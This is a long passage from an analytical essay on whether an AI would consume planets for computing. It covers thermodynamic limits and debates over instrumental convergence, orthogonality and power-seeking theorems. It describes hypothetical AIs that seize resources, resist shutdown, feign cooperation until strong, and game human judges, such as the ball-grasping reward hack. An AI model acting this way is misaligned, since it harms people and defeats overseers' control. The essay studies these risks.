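The inner shell's temperature cancels out, so the outer shell could do all the computing by itself. If the shells extract energy less efficiently than this ideal, adding an inner one lowers the total. The factor of 4/3 comes from the way radiation carries heat away. With it, a single shell at 300 K could perform about $1.7\times10^{47}$ erasures a second, somewhat more than the figure in the table, which comes from simple division.

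Bradbury's design does better when the computers use far more energy than Landauer's limit requires, as all present ones do. Their output then depends mainly on how much energy passes through them, and each shell can use the energy again. In Wright's example, five shells between 1,000 K and 10 K do 3.6 times as much work as the star's output would suggest, although much of the gain depends on the huge, cold outer shells. A matrioshka brain would therefore mainly suit a builder with inefficient computers and a lot of matter.

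### Signal delay

Signal travel time also causes delays in large computers. Light takes about 43 milliseconds to travel the Earth's diameter, and in that time a processor running at a billion cycles a second completes 43 million cycles. Light would take nearly half an hour to cross the 300 K shell around the Sun. Even in Lloyd's ten-centimetre laptop, a typical bit could flip billions of times while a signal crossed the machine.

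The communication delay matters little for work that splits into independent pieces, such as testing a trillion molecules separately, but it matters a lot when each step depends on the last and needs information from the whole machine. A planet-sized computer might be more like a civilisation of fast thinkers who communicate slowly than like one enormous mind. Sandberg noted in his 1999 essay on planet-sized computers that spreading a machine out makes it easier to cool but increases the delay.

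### Waste heat on Earth

Nearly all the energy a computer uses ends up as heat, and the Earth can lose that heat only by radiating it to space. The planet absorbs about $1.2\times10^{17}$ watts of sunlight and radiates the same amount, which corresponds to a temperature of about 255 K. This is lower than the average surface temperature of 288 K because the atmosphere traps heat. If computers powered by a source such as nuclear fusion gave off another $1.2\times10^{17}$ watts, the planet would have to radiate twice as much. Since radiated power rises with the fourth power of temperature, the radiating temperature would increase by a factor of $2^{1/4}$, or about 1.19, to 303 K.

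*Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024) uses a simple climate model in which the surface would warm by the same factor, to about 342 K (69 °C). That is above the paper's approximate threshold of 330 K for a "moist greenhouse", in which a planet can lose much of its water. Balbi and Lingam think the model probably underestimates the warming, because it leaves out changes the heat would cause in the atmosphere.

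Balbi and Lingam estimate that humanity's waste heat is now 0.04 watts per square metre, compared with 2.7 for the extra greenhouse effect. For waste heat to match the sunlight Earth absorbs, energy use would have to grow roughly 6,000-fold, which would take about 440 years at 2 per cent a year. An industry that doubled its energy use every year would achieve the same increase in less than 13 years.

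Solar power would heat the planet less, since most of the sunlight would have warmed it anyway. The extra warming would come from light that the Earth now reflects and dark panels would absorb. Perfectly black panels covering the whole planet would collect about $1.7\times10^{17}$ watts and raise its radiating temperature to about 279 K. To use more sunlight than that, a machine would have to collect it in space, and it would be better to keep the computers there too, so that their heat didn't warm the Earth.

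A machine that didn't need oceans could let the Earth get hotter still. At twice the absolute temperature, a surface radiates sixteen times as much heat. But erasing each bit also takes twice as much energy, so the machine would get at most eight times the computing, and only if its hardware could work at that temperature.

### Energy and cooling run out before mass

On these numbers, a machine on Earth would probably run short of power and cooling long before it ran short of matter. Suppose its computers, including their power supplies and radiators, used only one watt per kilogram, a very low figure. Then $1.2\times10^{17}$ watts would support $1.2\times10^{17}$ kilograms of machinery. That is about one fifty-millionth of the Earth's mass, equal to a layer of rock nine centimetres thick over the whole planet. At a kilowatt per kilogram, the layer would be less than a tenth of a millimetre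 thick.

An AI that wanted computing would therefore have little reason at first to mine the planet down to its core. Deep rock is of little use without a way to power and cool the computers made from it. Sunlight, fuel and surface area for radiators would be worth much more, and people need the surface too.

Mass matters more in space. If computers used a kilowatt per kilogram, enough of them to use the Sun's whole output would weigh about $3.8\times10^{23}$ kilograms, slightly more than Mercury, so building them would probably require taking a planet apart. At one watt per kilogram, they would weigh as much as 64 Earths. According to Wright, a shell one centimetre thick at the Earth's distance from the Sun would need roughly the mass of the Earth.

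But the returns on extra material diminish quickly. In Wright's calculation, once a shell surrounds the star, doubling the shell's mass adds only about 20 per cent to its computing, because it can spread out and run cooler. A builder with little material would do best to put it close to the star, where the light is strongest. Whether the builder stops at a modest swarm or goes on to dismantle every planet depends on how much it values such small gains.

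### Would it be better to wait?

If heat is the main constraint, a machine might compute more by saving its resources until the universe is colder. In *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017) proposed this as a possible reason why we see no aliens. Under their aestivation hypothesis, named after the way some animals sleep through a hot summer, old civilisations may have expanded, secured the materials they wanted and gone dormant.

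Their argument starts from Landauer's limit, which makes the minimum energy needed to erase a bit proportional to temperature. The radiation that fills space is now at about 3 K and cools as the universe expands. After about 1.4 trillion years it will approach a minimum of around $2.7\times10^{-30}$ K. A joule saved until then could, in principle, erase about $10^{30}$ times as many bits as a joule spent now. On these figures, converting the Earth's mass into energy in the far future would power more computing than converting the entire observable universe into energy today.

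The practical gain from waiting would be smaller, because at the lowest temperatures a computer the size of a cluster of galaxies would take about $10^{17}$ years to radiate away the heat from erasing one bit. Sandberg and colleagues thought a more realistic machine would run at about $10^{-8}$ K, a temperature that space will reach in around 270 billion years. Waiting until then would still multiply the computing that a given amount of energy could do by about 300 million.

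Bennett and colleagues replied that the argument assumes a computer must dump its unwanted information into the radiation of deep space. Today's universe contains plenty of other places to put it. Suppose a civilisation owns a hot block and a cold block. An engine running on the heat flow between them can power the erasing of bits and put the resulting disorder into the cold block. This can continue until the blocks reach the same temperature. If $S$ is their disorder, or entropy, at the start and $S_{\max}$ is the most they can hold with the energy they have, the number of bits they can erase is

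$$\frac{S_{\max}-S}{k\ln 2}.$$

This formula doesn't include the temperature of deep space, so waiting for space to cool gains nothing. Using the blocks now doesn't spoil a later opportunity either, because the civilisation still controls them and can later exploit the temperature difference between them and a colder universe. According to Bennett and colleagues, a civilisation has reason to wait only once it controls all the matter it can reach and has used up all the temperature differences within it.

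Sandberg and colleagues noted that other reservoirs could absorb the entropy from erasing bits, but presumed that making them would take work unless unused ones already existed in nature. The reply's strongest point is that many do, including every hot object near a cold one. Both sides rely on simplified models of the far future, and Bennett and colleagues say it is unclear whether even the late incentive to wait that they describe would remain in a more realistic cosmology.

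The disagreement matters less for the Skynet scenario than it might seem. Bennett and colleagues argue that the cooling of the universe gives a civilisation an extra reason to take control of as much matter as possible, including matter that is otherwise useless. The sleepers that Sandberg and colleagues imagined also expand before they settle down. A machine that followed their plan would try to take control of matter first, but might then leave most of it unconverted for billions of years.

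## Why would a machine want ever more matter and energy?

Physics limits what a machine could do with a planet, but a machine would use a planet only if that helped it achieve a goal. Nick Bostrom and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro developed the standard argument that it would, which doesn't assume that machines are greedy or ambitious.

### The chess robot

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), Omohundro argued that an AI with a harmless goal could still do a lot of harm. His example was a chess-playing robot, whose only goal in the version he gave in *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) is to win as many games as possible against good players. The robot needs computers to think with, and money would buy it chess books and tutors, so it has a reason to break into other people's computers and rob banks. It also has a reason to stop anyone who tries to unplug it.

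Other goals lead to much the same behaviour. In the talk that presented the paper, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro named space, time, matter and free energy (energy that can do work) as resources that help with almost any goal. He called the pursuit of them a "drive", meaning a tendency that a system will have unless something explicitly counteracts it. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, made a similar case but disliked the word because it suggests that the machine feels an urge. He gave the example of filing a tax return, which most people have good instrumental reasons to do but nobody would call a drive.

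The argument has four premises:

1. The machine chooses its actions to achieve some final goal.
2. More matter and energy would help it achieve that goal.
3. However much it already has, getting more is still worth the cost.
4. Nothing in its goal counts against harming people or taking what they need.

If all four are true, the machine will take what people need, provided it is strong enough and taking uses fewer resources than asking. Omohundro's list of ways to get others' resources runs from trade to murder, and a machine would choose among them on the same basis.

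Premises 1 and 2 are roughly true of many businesses. A supermarket chain pursues profit, and more land would help it, but it doesn't cover the country with shops. At some point another shop would cost more than it earned, and the law and the managers' consciences rule out some ways of getting land. The dispute about machines is largely over whether anything similar would restrain them.

### Could a brilliant machine have a pointless goal?

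According to the orthogonality thesis, a machine clever enough to take over the world could still use its resources to play chess, though a common first response is that it would be too wise to do so. By "intelligence" Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end, and that skill works equally well for any end. For example, software that finds the fastest route to a hospital can also find the fastest route to a casino.

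Bostrom draws some support from David Hume, who thought that beliefs never move anyone to act without a desire. If Hume was right, a machine could learn every fact about ethics and still want only chess. Bostrom's argument doesn't depend on Hume, because even if some beliefs motivate by themselves, a machine might have other desires strong enough to override them. It might also be highly intelligent without ever forming those beliefs, or be so alien that nothing inside it corresponds to a belief or a desire.

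Bostrom borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a man with normal concern for his future pain, except for pain on future Tuesdays. He would choose agony on a Tuesday over a mild ache on any other day. Parfit thought this irrational, but Bostrom argues that the man could still be an excellent planner, able to get all his operations scheduled for Tuesdays.

The thesis has a few exceptions. A very simple machine may be unable to hold a complicated goal, and a machine whose goal was to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. Stuart Armstrong defended a narrower version in *General Purpose Intelligence*. He argued that superintelligent agents with almost any goal could exist, and that if people can build human-level AI, they can build it with any goal. He then extended the result to any superintelligence that people could build, directly or indirectly.

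The arguments so far concern what is possible. The orthogonality thesis, for example, means that intelligence doesn't guarantee good goals, but it doesn't establish how often bad goals will turn up. A forecast of disaster needs a claim about that likelihood. According to AI Frontiers' *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* (2025), the classic arguments usually get one by treating an AI's goal as a random draw from all possible goals, few of which leave room for human survival. But developers keep the systems that do what customers want and discard or retrain the rest, which is an imperfect but strong filter. Bostrom also guessed that a machine that cares only about the digits of pi would probably be easier to build than one with human values. That was plausible in 2012, but it is much less so now that the leading systems begin by learning to imitate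 human writing.

The psychologist Steven Pinker accepts something very close to the thesis but draws the opposite conclusion. *Superintelligence 12*, a post from an online reading group on Bostrom's later book, quotes him as writing that "being smart is not the same as wanting something". Pinker thinks that people who fear an AI takeover are projecting "alpha-male psychology" onto machines. This is a good reply to the film, in which Skynet behaves like a frightened general, but a weaker one to Omohundro, whose robot has no wish to dominate anyone and would rob the bank to pay for tutors.

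### Paperclips and proofs

Bostrom's paperclip maximizer wants matter because it can make paperclips out of it. A paperclip weighs about a gram, and nearly a third of the Earth's mass is iron, so the planet contains enough iron for about $2\times10^{27}$ of them. Most of that iron is in the core, so the maximizer would eventually have to dig there, while a machine that only wanted computers would have little reason to at first.

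It would want some computers too, to plan the mining and design the factories. Omohundro gives a rule for dividing resources between such uses, which he calls the resource balance principle. If $N$ is the number of paperclips the machine expects to make in the end, and $m$ is the mass it gives to each use, it should shift matter around until

$$\frac{\partial N}{\partial m_{\text{computers}}} = \frac{\partial N}{\partial m_{\text{factories}}} = \frac{\partial N}{\partial m_{\text{wire}}}.$$

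The machine would stop building computers once another tonne of them would lead to fewer extra paperclips than a tonne of steel wire. Near the end of the project, when there is little left to plan, it would do best to turn most of its computers into paperclips too.

In JoshuaFox's example, a machine trying to solve the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that bears on how prime numbers are distributed, needs matter for computing. In *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe*, an entry on the website LessWrong, the machine converts the whole solar system for this purpose. The entry suggests that the idea may come from Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research.

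How much the extra computers would help depends on how the machine looks for a proof. If it blindly tries every possible string of symbols, each extra bit of length doubles the number of strings. The Sun's output is about $4\times10^{23}$ kilowatts, or roughly $2^{78}$ kilowatts. A machine that went from one kilowatt to the Sun's whole output, at the same efficiency, could therefore search strings only 78 bits longer in the same time, which is about ten characters of ordinary text. No competent mathematician searches like this, and one good idea could easily speed up the search more than the power of a star would. If an ordinary data centre could find a proof, the machine would have it before it had much use for the solar system. The worst case is a true hypothesis that the machine's axioms can't prove, because then the search would never end.

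Calculating the digits of pi, another of Bostrom's examples, is a purer case because there is always another digit. A machine would turn matter into computronium if it had a goal like this one, where more computing keeps adding value and, on JoshuaFox's condition, no other use of the matter would be better. For goals in general, the argument shows only that the machine would turn matter into whatever the goal needs, which could be steel wire or, for Omohundro's robot, an endless supply of good opponents.

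### When would it have enough?

Bostrom thinks a superintelligence would want more than a modest computer and a power supply, even if it had no rivals. People also gather far more than they need to survive, and he attributes much of this to status and competition for mates, but he gives two other reasons for a machine to do so. An advanced machine could use almost any matter for extra computers, backup systems or defences. Gathering more would also take very little effort, because a machine that could build a self-copying spacecraft would need only one successful launch, after which the copies would continue the work.

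Even a machine that cared about a single small region of space would have some use for the resources outside it. It could build computers there to work out how best to run its region, and defences to protect it. These benefits might be tiny. But if $V(R)$ is how well the machine expects to do with resources $R$, and $C(R)$ is what they cost it in terms of its own goal, it keeps expanding as long as

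$$\frac{dV}{dR} > \frac{dC}{dR},$$

and a tiny benefit is enough when the cost is tinier still. Bostrom accepts that expansion may not pay for a machine without such cheap technology, or for one whose equally powerful rivals have already claimed everything.

Asking for a fixed number of paperclips, say exactly one million, may not stop a machine from using ever more resources. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argued that "there is no reason for the AI to cease activity upon achieving its goal", because a reasonable machine would never assign exactly zero probability to having failed. It might have miscounted, or its cameras might be faulty, so it would count again and build more equipment to count better.

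Suppose the machine scores 1 if there are exactly a million paperclips and 0 otherwise, and it is 99.9 per cent sure of success. A round of checks and repairs would raise this to 99.99 per cent, adding 0.0009 to its expected score. The next round would add 0.00009. The gains shrink quickly but never reach zero, and with the job apparently done, the machine has no better use for its resources. It can turn any spare steel into cameras for checking its work, whereas a machine built to make endless paperclips would have to give up some paperclips to do that.

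A small penalty for each round changes the result. If each round takes 0.00005 off the score, the machine does two rounds and stops, because a third would lower its score overall. It would never do more than twenty rounds, however effective they were, because even complete certainty would add only 0.001 to its score. In general, a machine that starts with a doubt $d$ and loses $\lambda$ from its score for each unit of resources it uses will never use more than $d/\lambda$ units to remove the doubt.

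Bostrom made an exception for machines whose goals penalise effects on the world that are too wide-ranging. But a penalty that covers everything is hard to write. If the penalty covers only electricity use, the machine may waste people's time instead, or get another machine to do the work. Omohundro expected that a system strongly averse to changing its own code would build proxies to do the forbidden computing for it.

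A deadline would also help. The machine wants the paperclips to exist, so checking them is useful only while it can still fix a mistake. If the order is for a million paperclips by midnight tonight, a recount tomorrow can't affect whether it succeeded. A machine with no penalty for using resources might still keep checking whether its clock was right, so a deadline works best together with such a penalty.

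### Satisficing, caution and impatience

Another proposal is to build machines that settle for a good enough option instead of looking for the best one. The economist Herbert Simon observed that people usually do this, which is called satisficing. In the comments on *Superintelligence 12*, one reader argued that any sensibly designed mind would do the same. Another replied that human minds are messy products of natural selection, and that someone who wrote a mind from scratch could give it one thing to maximise. A third thought that nobody would pay the electricity bill for a machine that never stopped optimising, but this would restrain the machine only while it depended on people for its electricity.

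Satisficing removes the pressure to take more, but the machine could still take too much. If it accepts any plan with at least a 99 per cent chance of producing a million paperclips, a plan that involves seizing every steelworks in Europe may qualify. Whether it chooses that plan depends on the order in which it considers its options.

A machine may be more cautious about seizing power if there is a limit to how satisfied it can be. Suppose its satisfaction runs from 0 to 1, and it expects 0.9 if it goes on working under human supervision. If a successful takeover would bring it 1 and a failed one 0, it would try only if it thought its chance of success was above 90 per cent. A machine that valued every additional paperclip equally might expect a trillion times as many from a successful takeover, and would try even if its chance of success were one in a hundred billion. The cautious machine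 is much safer while it is weak, but Bostrom warned that a machine that cooperates because it benefits from doing so would turn on people as soon as it expected to do better without them.

An impatient machine would value distant rewards less. Bostrom argued that this wouldn't halt an expansion into space, because the resources needed to launch a spacecraft a hundred million years from now would be heavily discounted too, and the two discounts cancel out apart from a constant factor. That factor can be enormous, because it depends on the delay between spending the resources and getting the return. At a discount rate of 5 per cent a year, a spacecraft that took a thousand years to yield its return would have to yield about $1.5\times10^{21}$ times the resources spent on it, compared with 1.05 times for a factory that took one year. Moderate impatience would therefore protect other stars much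 better than the Earth, which would be safe only if the machine were too impatient to build a factory.

### Does a machine that understands human values share them?

The chess robot might kill because, as Omohundro put it, nothing in its simple goal gives murder a negative weight. He proposed adding "prosocial terms" to the goal and backing them with laws and enforcement like those that restrain human sociopaths. When he wrote this, nobody knew how to turn "don't hurt people" into code, but a language model can now explain what the sentence means.

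In *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* (2023), Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argued that this makes a large difference. A language agent is a program that repeatedly calls a language model and stores its goals, beliefs and plans in files as ordinary sentences. In one experiment, researchers filled a simulated town called Smallville with such agents. One agent, Sam Moore, began the day with the goal of running in a local election and spent it persuading the other residents to vote for him.

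Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini contrast language agents with systems that learn their goals from rewards. In another experiment, researchers trained such a system to open chests with keys in a world with many chests and few keys. When they moved it to a world with few chests and many keys, it still opened chests but also pursued keys for their own sake. If training led a machine to pursue money or computing power in the same way, it could want more without limit, even if its makers had given it a modest task. A language agent instructed to open chests has no reason to collect spare keys, and its instructions can also include a rule against harming humans.

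They estimated how much this might reduce the risk. Starting from a chance of about 10 per cent that human-level AI leads to a catastrophe through misalignment, they got 0.05 per cent on one set of assumptions and 1.9 per cent on a more modest set. They chose the size of each reduction for illustration, so neither result is a measurement.

AI Frontiers similarly argues that language models pick up roughly human goals, along with human reasoning, by learning to imitate human writing. On this view, it is hard to imagine Claude-4 or GPT-5 counting and recounting its paperclips until it has consumed the world.

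The classic reply is that an AI can understand a value without holding it, just as con artists understand trust at least as well as their victims do. In an example from *Superintelligence 12*, someone tells an AI to make people smile, and it manipulates their facial muscles. It knows what the person meant, but its goal is only to produce smiles.

This reply is strong if the goal is fixed before the machine understands anything, because nothing then leads the machine to revise the goal as it learns more. It is weaker for a language agent, which uses its understanding to interpret the goal. An agent built on a good language model would interpret "make people smile" much as a person would. One commenter on the reading-group post suggested asking for ten paperclips "without killing people or otherwise disturbing or destroying the world", and argued that a machine unable to understand those words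 couldn't understand "ten paperclips" either. As a point about understanding, this argument is much more convincing now than when programmers had to spell out every goal in code.

It is uncertain whether the language model that writes the plans is pursuing the goal stated in the sentence. Developers shape these models partly by rewarding answers that people approve of, and people can approve of bad answers. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini themselves describe a system that was trained with human feedback to grasp a ball but instead learned to hold its arm between the camera and the ball, which fooled the people judging it.

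They also consider a future model, which they call GPT-10, that develops its own goals and secretly works towards them while pretending to plan a Valentine's Day party. They think this unlikely because the model wouldn't know that its answers were steering an agent, and because carrying out a long plan would require it to leave notes in the agent's memory, where people could read them. The first reason is weaker now, since developers train models specifically to act as agents and tell them which tools they have. The second is stronger, but it depends on someone reading the notes and on the notes meaning what they appear to mean.

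AI Frontiers also warns about reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's R1. Developers first train these models to imitate human text, then reward them for correct answers to problems a computer can check. Board-game programs learned in a similar way, and people cannot understand some of their strategies. As more of a system's ability comes from this reward-based training, people can infer less about its goals from its initial training on human text.

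### Must an AI have stable goals?

Omohundro expected a self-improving machine to keep its goals stable. His argument starts with a traveller who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. The traveller could drive in circles for ever, using up fuel and gaining nothing, and an opponent could charge for every leg of the trip. According to a theorem in economics, an agent that can't be exploited in this way acts as if it gave every outcome a score and tried to get the highest score on average. Omohundro thought a self-improving machine would find and remove such weaknesses in itself. It would then protect its scoring system, because a change would lead it to act against its current goals. The chess robot would refuse to learn draughts, for example, because playing draughts would take time away from chess.

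The pressure towards consistency may be mild in practice. Bostrom pointed out that an agent that expects to meet no clever bookmakers, or simply refuses to bet, loses little by having some inconsistent beliefs, and may save itself effort by leaving them alone. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, also doubts that optimisation must turn agents into such maximisers. The theorem also doesn't specify what the scores must measure. A traveller who enjoys driving could circle the three cities all day and lose nothing by his own standards, and a machine could be consistent while caring only about the next ten minutes.

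Bostrom also lists cases in which an agent would change its goals on purpose. It might adopt the goal of keeping its promises so that others could safely make deals with it, or discard part of a goal that took up too much storage and almost never mattered. People do something similar when they choose to have a child, knowing that they will come to love someone they don't yet care about. Danaher (2014) observed in *Bostrom on Superintelligence 1* that Bostrom's defence of the orthogonality thesis relies on the possibility of final goals that are both stable and overwhelming. Bostrom claims only that a superintelligence could have such goals, which is enough to defend the thesis. To predict that a machine will spend centuries gathering resources, we must also show that its goals would last that long.

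In a simple language agent, the goal is a sentence in a file that the next user can replace. The underlying model may have lasting tendencies of its own, but the goal that directs the agent's plans often lasts only as long as the task. A goal that short-lived gives the agent no reason to launch a spacecraft that would be useful only in a thousand years, but the agent could still have a reason to take over a few thousand extra processors if they would help it finish the task sooner.

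## Has anyone proved that capable agents would seek power?

Nobody has proved that the kind of capable agent people are likely to build would seek power. Researchers have proved several theorems about idealised agents, but each relies on assumptions about what an agent wants or what choices it faces. Critics accept the mathematics but argue that it supports a much weaker conclusion than the Skynet scenario requires.

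### What a proof would have to show

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith wrote one of the best-known arguments that AI could take power from humanity. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, restates it as six claims about the period up to 2070:

1. It will become possible and affordable to build powerful AI agents.
2. People will have strong incentives to build them.
3. Agents with the goals their makers intended will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy.
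4. Some of the misaligned agents will seek power over humans in high-impact ways.
5. The problem will grow until humanity has lost all its power.
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe.

In Carlsmith's original, each claim is conditional on the earlier ones. Claims 3 and 4 depend on instrumental convergence. If power helps with almost any goal, developers will struggle to find a useful goal that gives an agent no reason to seek power, and an agent whose goal has gone wrong will probably have a reason to seek it.

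Thorstad separates three claims that people often run together under the name of instrumental convergence. Applied to power, they are:

- Goal Realization: power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals.
- Goal Pursuit: a wide range of agents would be likely to pursue power.
- Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: they would be likely to pursue so much of it that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control.

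Thorstad illustrates the gaps between these claims with money. Money would help with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. He does pursue money in a modest way, since he hopes for a monthly salary. Very few people want to rule the world, and most would find the prospect unappealing even if they expected to succeed. So Goal Realization and Goal Pursuit are true of humans, but Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is false. The argument for an AI takeover depends on Catastrophic Goal Pursuit being true of machines.

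### An agent that strips what it doesn't value

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, divided a model universe into separate regions. An agent sends resources to the regions and acts in each of them, and its actions can use up resources or produce more. It gives the final state $s_i$ of each region a score $U_i(s_i)$, adds up the scores,

$$U = \sum_i U_i(s_i),$$

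and follows whichever plan leads to the highest total. The agent is indifferent to a region if that region's score is the same whatever happens there.

Suppose people live in one region and the agent is indifferent to what happens there. Benson-Tilsen and Soares proved that if the agent can extract resources from that region without a lasting cost, and those resources would let it achieve a higher score elsewhere than the best it could reach without taking anything from the people, then every optimal plan takes something from the region. Taking the resources raises the agent's score elsewhere and doesn't lower its score for the people's region, so a plan that takes nothing from the people can't be the best one.

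They also built a toy version, the Bit Universe, in which each region is a string of 0s and 1s and the agent wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it values. The agent can burn a bit, which destroys it for good and yields a unit of energy, and can spend a unit to flip another bit. Say the agent's own region has ten 0s, and the people's region has ten bits in a pattern they like. If the agent uses only its own region, it has to burn five bits to flip the other five, and scores 5. If it burns all the people's bits, it can flip all ten of its own and score 10.

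A little concern for people wouldn't stop the agent. If it gets a bonus of 4 for leaving the people's pattern untouched, restraint is worth 9 and it still burns the pattern. With a bonus of 6, restraint is worth 11 and it leaves the pattern alone. Benson-Tilsen and Soares proved more generally that the agent interferes whenever the gain elsewhere exceeds the most it could lose in the people's region. Some kinds of concern don't help at all. An agent that also wants 1s in the people's region will overwrite or burn their pattern, because its preferences about the region differ from theirs.

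The model also bears on two hopeful arguments: that a clever machine would trade with people, and that it wouldn't bother with the Earth because space has so much energy. In the model, the agent trades only while trade gains it more than force would. It can also take resources from both space and the Earth, so the energy in space protects people only if stripping the Earth would use up more resources than it yields. Benson-Tilsen and Soares find that implausible, because an average square metre of land receives about $10^7$ joules of sunlight a day and holds about $10^8$ joules of chemical energy in plants and other living matter.

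They describe the theorems as mathematically easy and expect them to look trivial to anyone who already accepted Omohundro's argument. The theorems assume an agent that plans perfectly, knows how every action will turn out, isn't part of the universe it acts on, and is never burdened by having more resources. Under those assumptions, the result amounts to Catastrophic Goal Pursuit for an agent that cares too little about people and is strong enough to take everything they have, but it doesn't show how many agents would care too little.

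### Counting the goals that favour staying on

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, tried to find out what is true for most goals. They used a Markov decision process, a model in which an agent moves between states of the world and what happens next depends only on its present state and action. A reward function represents the agent's goal by giving every state a number. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, and an optimal policy collects the most reward. A discount rate $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 represents the agent's patience, and a reward $t$ steps away is multiplied by $\gamma^t$.

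Suppose a machine can either shut down for good or stay on and choose one of three end states, A, B and C, where it will remain forever. It maximizes its average reward over the long run, so only the end state matters. Any four different rewards, such as 1, 2, 3 and 4, can be assigned to shutdown, A, B and C in 24 ways. In six of them, shutdown gets the highest reward and the machine turns itself off. In the other 18, or three quarters, it stays on.

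The general proof takes any reward function that makes shutdown the best end state and swaps shutdown's reward with A's. A is now the best, so the machine stays on. Different reward functions remain different after the swap, so at least as many make staying on best as make shutdown best. Because B and C are also available, more make staying on best. With 1,000 end states in place of A, B and C, shutdown would be best in only one arrangement out of 1,001.

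Turner and colleagues applied the same reasoning to Pac-Man. They kept the maze and the ghosts but dropped the usual scoring. For most reward functions, a perfectly patient player still avoids immediate death, because many end states can be reached only by staying alive.

They define power as the average ability to achieve a range of goals. If $R(s)$ is the reward in state $s$, and $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the most discounted reward an agent could collect starting from there, then

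$$\mathrm{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\big],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over possible reward functions. The formula subtracts $R(s)$ because the agent has no control over where it starts, and the fraction in front keeps the result finite for very patient agents. If we draw each state's reward at random between 0 and 1, the shutdown state has a power of 1/2, the average of a single draw. The state that leads to A, B or C has a power of 3/4, the average of the highest of three draws.

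A machine's tendency to stay on depends on how much it values future rewards. If it cared only about its next state, it would compare one random reward with another, and would be as likely to shut down as to stay on. The option that gives more power also isn't always better. Turner and colleagues give an example in which one road leads to a junction with three end states and another leads to a junction with only two of those three. The three-way junction gives more power, but the other road is better for two thirds of goals because the three-way junction is a detour.

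The agents they study also know everything about their environment. This can have strange results, which they discuss in an appendix. For instance, some choice of lottery ticket would win the jackpot, but nobody would say that a person buying a ticket has the power to win. They offer a version of the definition for agents with limited knowledge, but their main theorems concern optimal policies.

Turner and colleagues conjecture, but don't prove, that very patient optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. They also say their results don't prove that superintelligent machines will seek power.

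Later theorems weaken some of the assumptions. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), Alexander Turner and Prasad Tadepalli extended the result in 2022 from optimal policies to a broad class of decision-makers that can be given a different objective. In 2023 Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar argued that an agent that learns one of the goals consistent with its behaviour in training is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. Their argument is closer to how developers make real systems, but it still concerns tendencies across a set of possible goals. Turner has since argued that trained systems don't generally optimise the reward used to train them, which makes it harder to apply theorems about reward functions to them.

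### Does training pick goals at random?

The three quarters in the example is a share of possible arrangements, and it would equal the probability that a machine stays on only if every arrangement were equally likely. The informal arguments usually rest on the same doubtful assumption. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but add that it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage bad power-seeking.

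Thorstad supports this objection with a different example. He can help an old lady across the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her, and he values these options at 1, −100, −150 and −500. If we shuffle the four values, 18 of the 24 arrangements make a crime his favourite option, the same share as for the machine at the fork. That doesn't mean he had a 75 per cent chance of becoming a criminal, because his upbringing and his capacity for moral learning made some arrangements far more likely than others. Adding more crimes to the list would increase the share of bad arrangements without making him more dangerous.

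His other example, Dreamland, shows that the count also depends on how finely the modeller divides up the world. It replaces the single shutdown state with ten connected states in which the machine harmlessly counts sheep forever. There are now 13 end states, ten of them in Dreamland, so about 77 per cent of the arrangements favour going there. If agents behaved like this, developers could make them safe by telling them about Dreamland. Thorstad has more sympathy for the reply that a sophisticated agent would see that the sheep-counting states are similar and value them about equally. But anyone who gives that reply can no longer use the fact that shutdown is just one state among many to argue that agents would avoid it.

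I think these examples show that the theorem alone can't give us a probability, but they don't establish that training gives machines good goals. Thorstad supports that more optimistic view partly by citing Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's point that language models understand human values well. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to imagine that it was a superintelligence told to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It answered that it would not, and gave sensible reasons. But a model's answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence about what it would do with real power.

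His argument is stronger when he asks how badly misaligned a machine would have to be to take over. A system that valued people drinking green tea slightly too much would be misaligned, but it would hardly overthrow humanity for that reason. A takeover requires an agent that gives far too little weight to humanity's loss of control, or one that values something else so much that this loss barely counts. The bonus in the Bit Universe is a simple example, since the agent there leaves people alone once it cares enough.

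### Keeping options open isn't conquest

Even if most goals favoured staying switched on, an agent could avoid shutdown without conquering anyone. Thorstad argues that Turner and colleagues' result would help explain why people couldn't switch off a machine that was already trying to disempower humanity, but that it gives no reason by itself to expect a machine to try.

We could argue that an agent has to control everything to keep its options open. Gallow tested claims like this with decision theory in *Instrumental Divergence*. He found that rational agents with randomly selected desires would be biased towards choices that leave less to chance and towards preserving their desires. Thorstad reports that Gallow's results also support a tendency to keep options open. But Gallow argues that disempowering people might close options, because it would leave fewer agents to interact with. A bias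 towards keeping options open is also weaker than a bias towards making them as secure as possible.

Gallow's first bias, towards leaving less to chance, could make an agent more or less likely to seize power. A war against humanity would be a gamble, but so would letting humans keep control of the off switch. His finding about desires is also disputed. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, a later paper, argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

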